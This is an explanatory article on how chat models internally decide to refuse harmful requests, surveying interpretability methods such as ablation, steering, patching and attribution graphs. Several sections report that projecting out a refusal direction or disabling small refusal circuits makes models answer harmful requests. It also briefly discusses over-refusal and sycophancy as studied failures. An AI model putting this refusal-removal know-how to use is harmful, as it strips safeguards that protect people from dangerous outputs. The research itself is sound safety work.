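# How language models internally decide to refuse harmful requests

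## What happens inside a chat model before it refuses

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained to answer users in the role of an assistant. The training also teaches the model to refuse certain requests, chiefly those whose answers could help someone cause harm. Developers shape this behaviour through examples and feedback rather than by writing a rule for which requests to refuse. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

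Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those mechanisms from the trained network. To explain refusal, they study which internal steps occur, and in what order, between the model receiving a harmful request and producing a word such as "Sorry". These steps could help explain why chat models sometimes comply with requests they should decline and sometimes decline harmless ones (over-refusal). *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill the lights in a room. Either failure could occur because the model represents the request wrongly, or because a correct representation has too little effect on the reply.

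### From the request to the first word

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and it produces one new token at a time. Before a user's request reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. The template tokens after the request are the assistant-start tokens (some papers call them post-instruction tokens), and they are the last tokens the model processes before it begins its reply.

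For each token the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. The list starts out as a code for the token alone, and every layer reads it and adds to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions, where x is the residual stream at one token:

- x′ = x + Attention(x and the streams of all earlier tokens)
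- x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one token at a time. In the Dallas question, a feed-forward layer can add the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and attention can carry that fact forward to the end of the prompt. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

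The first few tokens of a reply to a harmful request often determine the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers also tested base versions of such models, which have had no safety training, and forced their replies to begin with a refusing phrase. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without the phrase and to between 2.1% and 16.4% with it, depending on the wording. For base Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models learn from ordinary writing that texts opening with a refusal seldom go on to help, so safety training can achieve a good deal by changing the opening alone. When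 Qi and colleagues compared chat and base models position by position, the largest differences were in the first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models in these terms.

A chat model starts to form a refusal before it forms the words. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple classifier to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated any of its reply. Across seven open models, the classifier separated requests the model would refuse from those it would answer with a score of 0.992 to 0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, began 87 of its 91 refusals on a standard test set with "I'm sorry, but I". Yet when the researchers converted the states of its intermediate layers directly into word predictions, "sorry" did not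 become the top prediction until layer 22 or 23 of 28.

Many experiments use the first word of a reply to measure refusal, a method that calls for some care. In the same work, on a broader set of prompts, a detector that compared openings with a list of known refusal phrases missed 2.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals but 20.3% of Qwen2.5's. Most of the missed replies opened with deflection, pushback or wording not on the list. Only 4.3% of them began as if to comply and declined later.

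### Tools for reading the internal state

The numbers in the residual stream have no labels, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a request for a capital city. Single neurons usually don't work as features because most respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions, which works as long as only a few are active at once.

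A direction is a line in the space of all possible internal states. If v is a direction of length one and h is the residual stream at some token, the product v · h measures how far the state lies along that line, and so how strongly the model represents the concept the line stands for. A Texas direction would give a high value for the Dallas question and a low one for the same question about Oakland. Sharkey and colleagues find good support for the claim that models represent some concepts this way, but several studies contradict the stronger claim that models represent all concepts this way.

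A probe is a simple classifier, such as the one from Howard and colleagues, that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's internal states. If a probe could tell Texas prompts from California prompts, that would show that the information is present in those states, but not that the model uses it to answer "Austin". Similarly, a probe that predicts refusal does not by itself explain how the model decides to refuse.

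Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not need a concept chosen in advance. It is a small network that rewrites an internal state as a few active features from a very large dictionary, then rebuilds the state from them. Researchers name each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it. For the Dallas question, they might find one feature for Dallas and one for capitals. The rebuilding loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers passed GPT-4's states through an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model's performance fell to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text have one, so a missing refusal feature may only reflect the autoencoder's training data. *Sparse Transformer*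 (2026) raises the more basic concern that, without a known correct answer for comparison, nobody can verify that a given feature belongs to the model and is not an artefact of the reconstruction.

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the state it is given, whereas a transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward layer and reconstructs the layer's output (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). Transcoder features approximate the layer's computation, so researchers can use them to trace how a model gets from Dallas to Texas. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) also found transcoder features easier to interpret than those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data.

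Researchers can use transcoders to draw an attribution graph, which shows, for one prompt, which features contributed to which others and to the output word. The method comes from *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the model the Dallas question as an unfinished sentence. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the model itself, the Texas features weakened. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

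The interventions matter because the graph describes a substitute model that only approximates the original. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that some chains of several links may not exist in the real model. Their graphs also took the attention patterns as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) began to explain those patterns. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for drawing such graphs on open-weights models, so other groups can now apply the method.

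### The proposed pathway

Lindsey and colleagues proposed that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses through a chain of features like the one in the Dallas example, but with more steps. They based this partly on an attribution graph for a single refusal. In this proposal, some features respond to dangerous content, and others respond to a user asking the Assistant for something, which distinguishes, for example, a request for a weapon from a news report about one. Together, these activate "harmful request" features, which activate refusal features. The refusal features then raise the probability of a first word such as "I" or "Sorry".

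The project behind the paper by Arditi and colleagues began in 2023, when Arditi and Obeso ran informal first experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat. They wrote 32 requests of identical form, each asking how to make an object. Half the objects were dangerous, and the other half were things like a pie or a teddy bear. They measured refusal as the model's score for "Sorry" minus its score for "Sure". They then used activation patching, which meant running the model on a harmless request and replacing its internal state at one chosen place with the state recorded during a harmful request.

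Patching the object's own token in early layers raised the refusal score, as expected, because this amounts to changing the object. Patching the last token in late layers also raised it, because this amounts to swapping the output. Unexpectedly, so did patching a bracket in the template marker after the request, at layers 5 to 15. With that state replaced, the model refused to explain how to make a pie while still writing about pies. Most of the effect came from attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Six heads were enough to produce something like a refusal, and doubling their contribution made it explicit. Arditi and Obeso suggested that the model represents the task and its harmfulness separately. In their account, early and middle layers compute harmfulness from the task, and later layers use both, producing refusal text if the harmfulness feature is active.

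In the comments on their write-up, a reader asked whether damping the six heads would make the model answer harmful requests. The pair had tried this, and the model still refused strongly, so the heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary. However, subtracting the heads' average signal from the residual stream could suppress refusal. Another commenter proposed that the heads might represent different kinds of harm, which the model pools, and that other heads might work against refusal. This work covered only one small model and one kind of request and is now of historical interest, but the disagreement it started remains unresolved.

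### Three rival pictures

The simplest account is that the same internal signal represents harm and triggers refusal. Arditi and colleagues found support for this in 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Each model has a "refusal direction" in its internal state, and removing it reduces refusal while adding it causes refusal. However, they computed this direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, which differ both in content and in the reply they receive. They acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

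In another account, a signal for harm comes first and a separate signal for refusal follows. In three open models, Zhao and colleagues found that the state at the last token of the request mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, while the state at the last template token mainly reflects whether the model will refuse. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar split across layers in a multilingual model. The signal that separates harmful from harmless requests is weak and peaks at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal keeps growing into the late layers. The two point in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine that never exceeds 0.10, where 1 would mean the same direction.

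The remaining possibility is that refusal has many partly redundant routes, as the failed attempt to disable six heads suggested. Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals and fell into loose groups by meaning. They took this as a sign that the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. Other results favour a compact mechanism. In three models, *SafeEvo* (2026) isolated refusal circuits, sets of components that together produce refusal, containing less than 1% of each model's parameters. Disabling these circuits cut refusal rates to between 0% and 0.63%. However, these were base models, which refused only 15% to 48% of harmful requests to begin with, and chat training may well add routes that they lack.

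Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, ranked the connections in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that lead up to its refusal direction. When they disabled the 3,000 highest-ranked connections out of about 261,000, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 93.8% to 20.3%. Disabling about 1% of the connections therefore prevented most refusals, but not all of them.

The three accounts predict different results from ablation, which means removing a single component while the model runs. If harm and refusal are one signal, no intervention should remove the refusal and leave the recognition of harm intact. If they are two signals, this should be possible, and removing the harm signal should weaken the refusal signal downstream. If there are many routes to refusal, most single removals should change little. Researchers cannot tell which account is right by adding a signal and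 watching the model refuse because, as Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu stress, a direction that changes behaviour when researchers intervene on it may not be one the model uses on its own.

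## How ablation experiments test a pathway

In an ablation experiment, researchers run a model twice on the same request, once normally and once with an internal component removed. They can then compare the replies and the other features inside the model, for example to see whether removing harm features weakened the refusal features. Researchers also add signals, swap them between runs, or restore them after removing them, to answer different questions about a pathway.

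### The interventions

To remove a direction, researchers subtract the part of the internal state that lies along it, which is called projecting out the direction. If h is the residual stream at one token and r is the direction, scaled to length one, the new state is:

h′ = h − (h · r) r

If a residual stream has only three numbers, h = (2, 1, 3), its component along the direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is h · r = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2. Subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0) leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3). The component of h′ along r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and everything perpendicular to r is unchanged. Later layers can write the same signal back, so Arditi and colleagues removed the component along their refusal direction at every layer and every token.

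A reading of zero can itself be a little unusual, for example when ordinary requests average 0.5. Mean ablation sets the reading to that average, which in this example gives h′ + 0.5r = (1.1, −0.2, 3). Researchers face the same choice between zero and the average when they ablate a neuron or an attention head. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most components. Sparse-autoencoder features are an exception, because most of them are zero on most texts.

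Steering changes a signal's strength instead of removing it. The formula is h′ = h + αr, where α sets how much of r is added. With α = 4, the state in the example becomes (4.4, 4.2, 3), and its reading rises from 2 to 6. To steer with a sparse feature, researchers multiply its activity by a chosen number or hold it at a chosen value. Lindsey and colleagues used feature interventions to check their account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request involving bleach and ammonia.

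Activation patching copies a state from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the result depends on which run supplies the state. Copying a state from a harmful request into a run on a harmless one tests whether that state is enough to produce a refusal. The reverse patch, from a harmless request into a run on a harmful one, tests whether the refusal depends on the state that was replaced.

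Patching only tests what differs between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Patching between them locates the components that handle the landmark, but not those that detect that the sentence is in English. Similarly, patching between two requests that differ only in the object the user asks about can reveal components that respond to harm, but not dialogue-role features, because both prompts use the same chat template.

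Restoration combines ablation with patching. Researchers remove an early component, then return one later component to the value it had in the normal run. The restoration fraction measures how much of the behaviour comes back:

restoration fraction = (restored − ablated) / (normal − ablated)

A fraction of 0 means that nothing came back, and 1 means that everything did.

### A toy pathway

Suppose a request activates a harm feature with strength h = 0.9 and a dialogue-role feature with strength d = 0.6 (h is now a single number, not a whole state). Together they activate a refusal feature with strength f = max(0, h + d − 1), which is 0.5 here. The model refuses if f exceeds 0.25. A news report about a weapon might have h = 0.9 and d = 0, and a request for a pie recipe might have h = 0 and d = 0.6. In both cases f is 0, so the model does not refuse.

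| Intervention | h | d | f | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| Remove h | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Answers |
| Remove d | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| Remove f | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | Answers |
| Remove h, then restore f | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Refuses |

Removing any one of the three features stops the refusal, so all three are necessary for it on this request, but only f is sufficient. If a researcher patches h = 0.9 into the middle of a run where d is 0, f stays at 0 and the model does not refuse, whereas setting f to 0.5 produces a refusal whatever the values of h and d. An experimenter who only patched features one at a time into runs where h and d both start at 0 would therefore miss both h and d. Heimersheim and Nanda show that when either of two components is enough for the behaviour, removing them one at a time misses both, though patching finds them.

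The table also gives evidence that h comes before f, because removing h lowers f while removing f leaves h at 0.9. In a real model, the second result can be trivial. Information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so removing a feature at layer 20 cannot change anything the researcher reads at layer 10. The second result is informative only if the researcher can also measure the harm signal after the point where the refusal feature acts.

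The last row is evidence of mediation, meaning that h affects the reply through f. Mediation can be partial. Suppose the model's decision depends on a refusal score, and h adds 0.1 to this score directly and 0.5 through f. Removing h lowers the score from 0.6 to 0, and restoring f brings it back to 0.5. The restoration fraction is 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%, and the other 17% of the effect bypasses f. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu disabled connections that feed the refusal direction. Restoring only the reading along that direction recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal signal.

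Researchers learn little from restoring activations unless they restore only a small part of the model's activity. A component's normal value reflects everything that fed into it during the normal run. If researchers restore the entire residual stream at every token of some layer, the model's output must return to normal, regardless of which features carried the signal.

Restoration alone may not rule out another arrangement, in which the harm feature acts on the output directly while the refusal feature reads the harm feature and amplifies its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this looks the same as mediation when researchers patch whole components. Path patching separates the two cases by letting a change reach only one chosen later component. If harm features still affect the output when the change cannot pass through the refusal features, a direct connection exists.

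The toy model can also include a backup, in which a second trace of harm, k = 0.35, feeds a feature b = max(0, k − f). The model now refuses if f + b exceeds 0.25. Normally f is 0.5, which keeps b at 0. Removing h lowers f to 0, but b then rises to 0.35 and the model still refuses. A researcher who looked only at the reply would conclude that h plays no part. Removing only k doesn't change the reply either, because b is already 0. The model answers only when the researcher removes both h and k.

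Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that do not normally perform a task but take it over when researchers disable the heads that do. They cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect. The toy backup also makes up 70%, so the total falls from 0.5 to 0.35. A graded score would show this drop even though the reply does not change. Backups could also explain why Llama-2-7b-chat still refused after Arditi and Obeso damped the six heads they had found.

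### Scoring a refusal

The result of an ablation can depend on how researchers measure refusal. A simple method is to search the reply for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues used a list of twelve, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of them. This method misses refusals that use other phrases, as Howard and colleagues found with Qwen2.5. It also counts a helpful answer that contains "I cannot" as a refusal, and it counts gibberish as compliance.

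Arditi and colleagues therefore also used Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It measures whether a reply is harmful, not whether the model refused, since a safe reply could be a refusal, an evasion or a harmless answer to a different question. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also found Llama Guard unreliable on incoherent replies, but their descriptions of the error conflict. In the main text, they write that it gives such replies low risk scores, but in the appendix they write that it often flags nonsense as unsafe. They switched to the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, which checks whether the reply does what the request asked. The two classifiers disagreed, for example, on a reply that repeated the word "the" and on one that gave generic advice on starting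 a small business. HarmBench's classifier counted neither as complying with the harmful request.

The third common measure needs no reply at all. Researchers choose the tokens that usually begin a model's refusals, such as "I", and add up the probabilities that the model gives them as its first word. If the total is P, the refusal score is its log-odds:

log-odds = ln(P / (1 − P))

A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, 0.99 gives 4.6, and 0.01 gives −4.6. The logarithm matters because components add to a model's logits, not to its probabilities. A component that raises the log-odds by 2 lifts P from 0.50 to 0.88, but from 0.99 only to 0.999, so the same contribution would look large or negligible if measured in probability. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer scores that are roughly linear in the logits, at least while researchers are still searching for the components involved.

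Log-odds can also distinguish interventions that would look the same in a count of refusals. In Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's tests, removing the refusal direction at layer 15 alone lowered the average log-odds from 4.9 to −4.1, and removing it at every layer lowered them to −12.6. Both results correspond to a probability below 2% that the reply opens with a refusing word.

However, the measure covers only the first word, and "I" can also begin a helpful answer. A low score can result from damage to the model as well. A broken model that guessed evenly among 100,000 tokens would score about −11.5 if one token counted as a refusal. That would look like a very thorough removal of refusal, even though the model could not answer anything.

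The measures can also disagree when the model still works. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu disabled their 3,000 highest-ranked connections, the average log-odds that a reply would open with a refusing word fell from 4.9 to −9.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.00006. But a classifier trained to recognise refusals counted 20.3% of the full replies as refusals. The log-odds may have stayed high on some prompts, or the model may have opened in another way and declined later. Reporting only the log-odds would have overstated the effect.

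### Why steering is weaker evidence

A direction can control refusal without being part of the model's usual route to it. Suppose the reading along a direction never exceeds 1 on real prompts, and a unit with strength max(0, reading − 2) promotes the word "Sorry". If a researcher steers the reading up to 4, the unit switches on and the model refuses. The researcher would seem to have found a cause of refusal, even though the unit never contributes to refusals on real prompts.

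Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created this situation deliberately. They added hidden units to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each unit had a threshold slightly above the highest value any test prompt produced, so it stayed inactive and the models behaved as before. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions on two grammatical tasks, choosing the right verb form and choosing "he" or "she". They could switch the hidden units off, so they knew which interventions succeeded only because of those units.

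Interventions optimised to change the answer tended to work through the hidden units. On the pronoun task, the hidden units supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of one widely used search method's successes when they pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. Checking whether the altered state looked natural did not help to identify successes that relied on hidden units. On the same task, these were often closer to natural states than genuine successes were.

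Liu and Chen had more success testing neurons further downstream. They held each neuron within the range seen in normal runs that gave the same answer, and checked whether the decision changed. This worked well when the hidden route pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal.

How often this happens in unmodified models is less clear. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on the verb task in one setting, where Liu and Chen had barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. None of these experiments concerned refusal, and researchers usually compute refusal directions from averages instead of optimising them to change the output. The results are therefore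 a reason to test how a refusal direction works, but they are not evidence that it is an artefact.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found a milder version of the problem in a real chat model when they studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Steering along a sycophancy direction cut the model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. They then compared runs where instructions made the model sycophantic with runs where instructions made it the opposite. Swapping only the value along that direction removed 30% of the difference between the runs in how strongly the model preferred sycophantic answers to normal ones, while swapping the whole internal state at that layer removed 81%. The direction was a cause of the behaviour, but most of the instructions' effect did not pass through it.

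### Controls and common errors

Even interventions that use only natural values can create unnatural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometrical example. Suppose that a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first number from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. The researchers found that three common intervention methods also produced unnatural states in real models. Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the part that changed, but misleading if it activates computations that the model does not normally use.

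Large interventions make such departures more likely. Grant and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by up to 15. Yeo and colleagues multiplied harm features by −3 to test whether they drive refusal features. Sparse-autoencoder features are normally zero or positive, so this goes well past removing the signal and reverses it. They found that Llama-3.1-8B became unstable with a multiplier of −5. An effect that appears when a feature is set to zero, or to a value it takes on real prompts, is therefore better evidence than one that needs an extreme setting.

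A random control shows how much effect any similar disturbance would have. When Yeo and colleagues reversed the harm features, the refusal features of Gemma-2-2B weakened by 48%. Reversing a random set with a hundred times as many features weakened them by only 5%. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 51% and 19%, so less of the effect there was specific to harm. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu disabled three random sets of connections, matched to the set they had selected, the refusal score stayed between 4.55 and 4.70, close to its normal 4.94.

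A random direction can be too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a state's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the state's length. Projecting it out removes very little, so almost any direction that researchers had selected would have a larger effect. A fairer comparison changes the state by the same amount for both directions.

A drop in refusals may also mean that the model no longer works properly. When Yeo and colleagues compared ways of choosing refusal features, suppressing those that differed most in activity between harmful and harmless prompts cut Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 62.2% to 23.2%. Suppressing the features chosen by their own method cut it only to 60.1%. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, most models kept their scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics but did worse on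 TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers suggest that this test comes close to subjects that models refuse, such as misinformation and stereotypes. If so, the lower scores may result from removing refusal rather than from general damage.

Some experiments hold the model's attention patterns fixed while they change a feature. This makes the effects easier to trace, but it also prevents the change from affecting which earlier tokens the model draws on. If dialogue-role features work by directing attention from the assistant-start tokens back to the request, removing them with attention frozen would appear to have little effect. This mechanism is plausible because Arditi and colleagues found that the attention heads contributing most to the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B normally focus on the request.

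Researchers can also be misled if they test a component on the same prompts they used to choose it, because with thousands of candidates, some will do well on any set of prompts by luck. Arditi and colleagues computed and selected their directions on one collection of requests and tested them on others. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu divided 748 questions into five separate groups for the different stages of their work. Yeo and colleagues instead chose features on their evaluation prompts, explaining that they wanted to find the features behind those refusals, not to show that the features generalise. Their comparison of selection methods is therefore weak evidence of how well the chosen features would work on new requests.

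*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining methods because each has different blind spots. According to the paper, the evidence for a circuit is strong when patching the circuit restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and the effect carries over to new examples.

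## One refusal traced from request to reply

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. The prompt doesn't mention this danger, and the model will write an advertisement for either substance alone, so it has to infer the danger from the combination.

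### Drawing the graph

The researchers worked backwards from the reply's first token, "I". They took it as a good proxy for the initial decision to refuse, because Anthropic trained Claude to begin refusals with phrases such as "I apologize".

The attribution graph describes a substitute model built from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one, whereas an ordinary transcoder feature writes only at the layer it reads. A signal that several layers of the real model pass along or amplify can therefore appear as one feature instead of a chain of near-copies. For one test prompt in *Circuit Tracing*, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with ordinary ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235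 are active at a typical token.

For each prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, in the form of "error nodes", and they hold the attention patterns at the values they took in the real run. The input to any feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features:

contribution of s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose a danger feature with activity 2 connects with weight 0.4 to a harmful-request feature, and a dialogue-role feature with activity 1 connects to it with weight 0.3. They contribute 0.8 and 0.3, so the harmful-request feature receives a total of 1.1 and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. With a negative weight, the earlier feature would inhibit the later one.

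To rank features by importance, the researchers rescale the inputs to each feature so that their sizes add up to 1. The danger feature then supplies 0.73 of the harmful-request feature's input. If the harmful-request feature in turn supplies half the input to "I", the danger feature's influence along this path is 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.36. A direct connection worth 0.1 would raise its total influence to 0.46. If A is the table of all rescaled connections, adding up the paths of every length gives:

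B = A + A² + A³ + …

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers discard the least influential ones. This usually removes about nine in ten features and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then sort the remaining features by hand into groups with related meanings. They fix the groups and labels before running any ablations, so they cannot adjust either to fit the results.

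### The steps in the graph

The graph for the bleach and ammonia request contains these main groups:

1. Word features respond to "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia", and another group responds to the combination of cleaning and ammonia.
2. Danger features respond to the hazards of mixing bleach with ammonia or with related household products such as vinegar.
3. Dialogue-role features respond to the fact that a human has made a request and that the Assistant should reply.
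4. Harmful-request features respond to a human asking for something harmful. The danger features help to activate them.
5. Refusal features respond to situations where the Assistant should refuse. The harmful-request features activate them.
6. Output features raise the probability of "I" as the first word of a refusal. The refusal features activate them.
7. Warning features respond to the Assistant warning a user. The dialogue-role and refusal features inhibit them.

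Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between groups 4, 5 and 6 are fuzzy, so the features are less neatly separated than the steps in the chain. They also noticed that harmful-request features are often active on the newline tokens between the request and the word "Assistant". Arditi and Obeso's patching experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat pointed to a similar place, a bracket in the template marker after the request.

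A warning would be a sensible answer to someone who wants to promote a dangerous mixture. The model has features that make a warning more likely, but the groups of features that lead to refusal suppress them. The researchers suggest that Anthropic's training pushed the model so strongly towards its standard apology that the apology displaces a warning that would otherwise be appropriate.

### Removing parts of the pathway

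Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing three parts of it in the real model and recording what the model wrote when it always chose the most probable next token. The table gives the activity of other feature groups as a percentage of normal. "Refusal groups" means the refusal features and the output features for "I". The lower of their two figures comes first.

| Suppressed group | Harmful-request features | Refusal groups | Warning features | Reply |
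|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 35% | 0% and 55% | 0% | The advertisement, with a warning later |
| Harmful request | (suppressed) | 48% and 53% | 88% | More a public safety notice than an advertisement |
| Dialogue role | 84% or more | 2% and 16% | 122% | An immediate warning |

When the researchers suppressed the danger features on the prompt, the model complied. It still added a warning eventually, because the suppression didn't extend to its reply. Once the model wrote "bleach" and "ammonia", those words could activate the features again.

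Suppressing the harmful-request features instead stopped the model from refusing, but the danger features stayed active, and the model wrote about the hazard rather than promoting the product. The knowledge that the mixture is dangerous can therefore shape a reply without causing a refusal. At least for this prompt, this counts against the simplest account of refusal, in which one signal both represents the danger and triggers the refusal.

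Suppressing the dialogue-role features gave the least expected result. In the proposed pathway, these features help activate the harmful-request features, yet suppressing them reduced harmful-request activity by no more than 16%, while the refusal groups lost most of their activity. In this example, the dialogue format seems to matter mainly later, when the model turns a recognised harmful request into a refusal. The warning features also rose above their normal level, as expected if the dialogue-role and refusal features had been inhibiting them.

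In the first two experiments, at least one refusal group kept about half of its normal activity, but this was not enough to make the model refuse. Some of that activity must come from other inputs, since the researchers had suppressed the main ones. A study that only checked whether refusal features were on or off would have missed the drop in activity.

The researchers multiplied the activity of each group by −2 or −3, which reverses the signal instead of just removing it. *Circuit Tracing* links the choice of such strengths to the part of the model's activity that the features don't capture. If the danger features represent only some of the model's knowledge about the mixture, setting them to zero might leave enough of it to trigger a refusal. Reversing them can compensate for the missing part, but it risks putting the model in an unnatural state. General damage to the model is still an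 unlikely explanation for the results, because the advertisement, the safety notice and the warning each fit the label of the group that the researchers had suppressed.

The percentages are less reliable evidence than the replies. In these experiments, the researchers hold the model's activity at the altered values up to a chosen layer and let the model run normally from there. Before that layer, the direct effects on other features match the graph automatically, so only effects after it can show where the real model departs from the graph. The researchers also usually try several layers and keep the one with the largest effect, which makes a connection look stronger than it would at a typical layer. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important check.

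The results show that refusal on this prompt depends on all three groups of features. They fit the proposed order, but danger features may also act directly on refusal features. The experiments did not test mediation by restoring the harmful-request features after suppressing the danger features.

### A direct request for a weapon

The same study includes a simpler case, in which a user asks how to make a bomb and the model refuses at once. The graph again starts from the "I" of the reply. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Together with the dialogue-role features and features for requests, those features activate the harmful-request and refusal features that promote "I".

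Here the danger is explicit in the user's words, so the model does not need to recall a chemical reaction, but it still has to combine a topic with an action. In the bleach and ammonia prompt, the comparable step is connecting two harmless substances to the danger of mixing them. In both graphs, features for specific concepts come before the general harmful-request features.

In another case, where the refusal came late, the model represented the topic before it represented the specific request. When Lindsey and colleagues activated one feature for the specific request at ten times its usual strength, harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for the topic alone raised the probability of refusal from almost nothing to 6%, but no strength they tried made refusal the most likely reply.

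This result supports the distinction between a dangerous topic and a dangerous request. The model seems to refuse mainly because it represents someone asking for help with something harmful, and much less because the prompt contains an alarming word. As is common with steering, the test relies on an unnatural change, here a tenfold increase that is far outside the normal range. The comparison with the topic features makes it less likely that any strong disturbance related to weapons would have produced the same refusal.

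### Connections across many prompts

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but some of the weights between transcoder features are the same on every prompt. Each feature has a decoder, the pattern that it writes into the residual stream, and an encoder, the pattern that it reads. The fixed weight from an earlier feature i to a later feature j measures how well the two match:

V = (sum of i's decoders for the layers before j) · (j's encoder)

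With millions of features sharing one residual stream, many pairs match by accident. Two features may have a large weight between them and yet never be active on the same text, in which case the weight has no effect on anything the model does. *Circuit Tracing* calls this interference and reduces it by taking into account how often the features are active together. If a stands for a feature's activity and E for an average over many texts, the adjusted weight is:

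adjusted V = V × E[a(i) × a(j)] / E[a(j)]

Suppose a harmful-request feature is active at strength 1 on 10 of 1,000 tokens. A feature for blackmail is active at strength 1 on 8 of those 10 and has a fixed weight of 0.5. The ratio is 0.008 / 0.01 = 0.8, so the adjusted weight is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An unrelated feature with a fixed weight of 2 that is never active on those 10 tokens gets an adjusted weight of 0.

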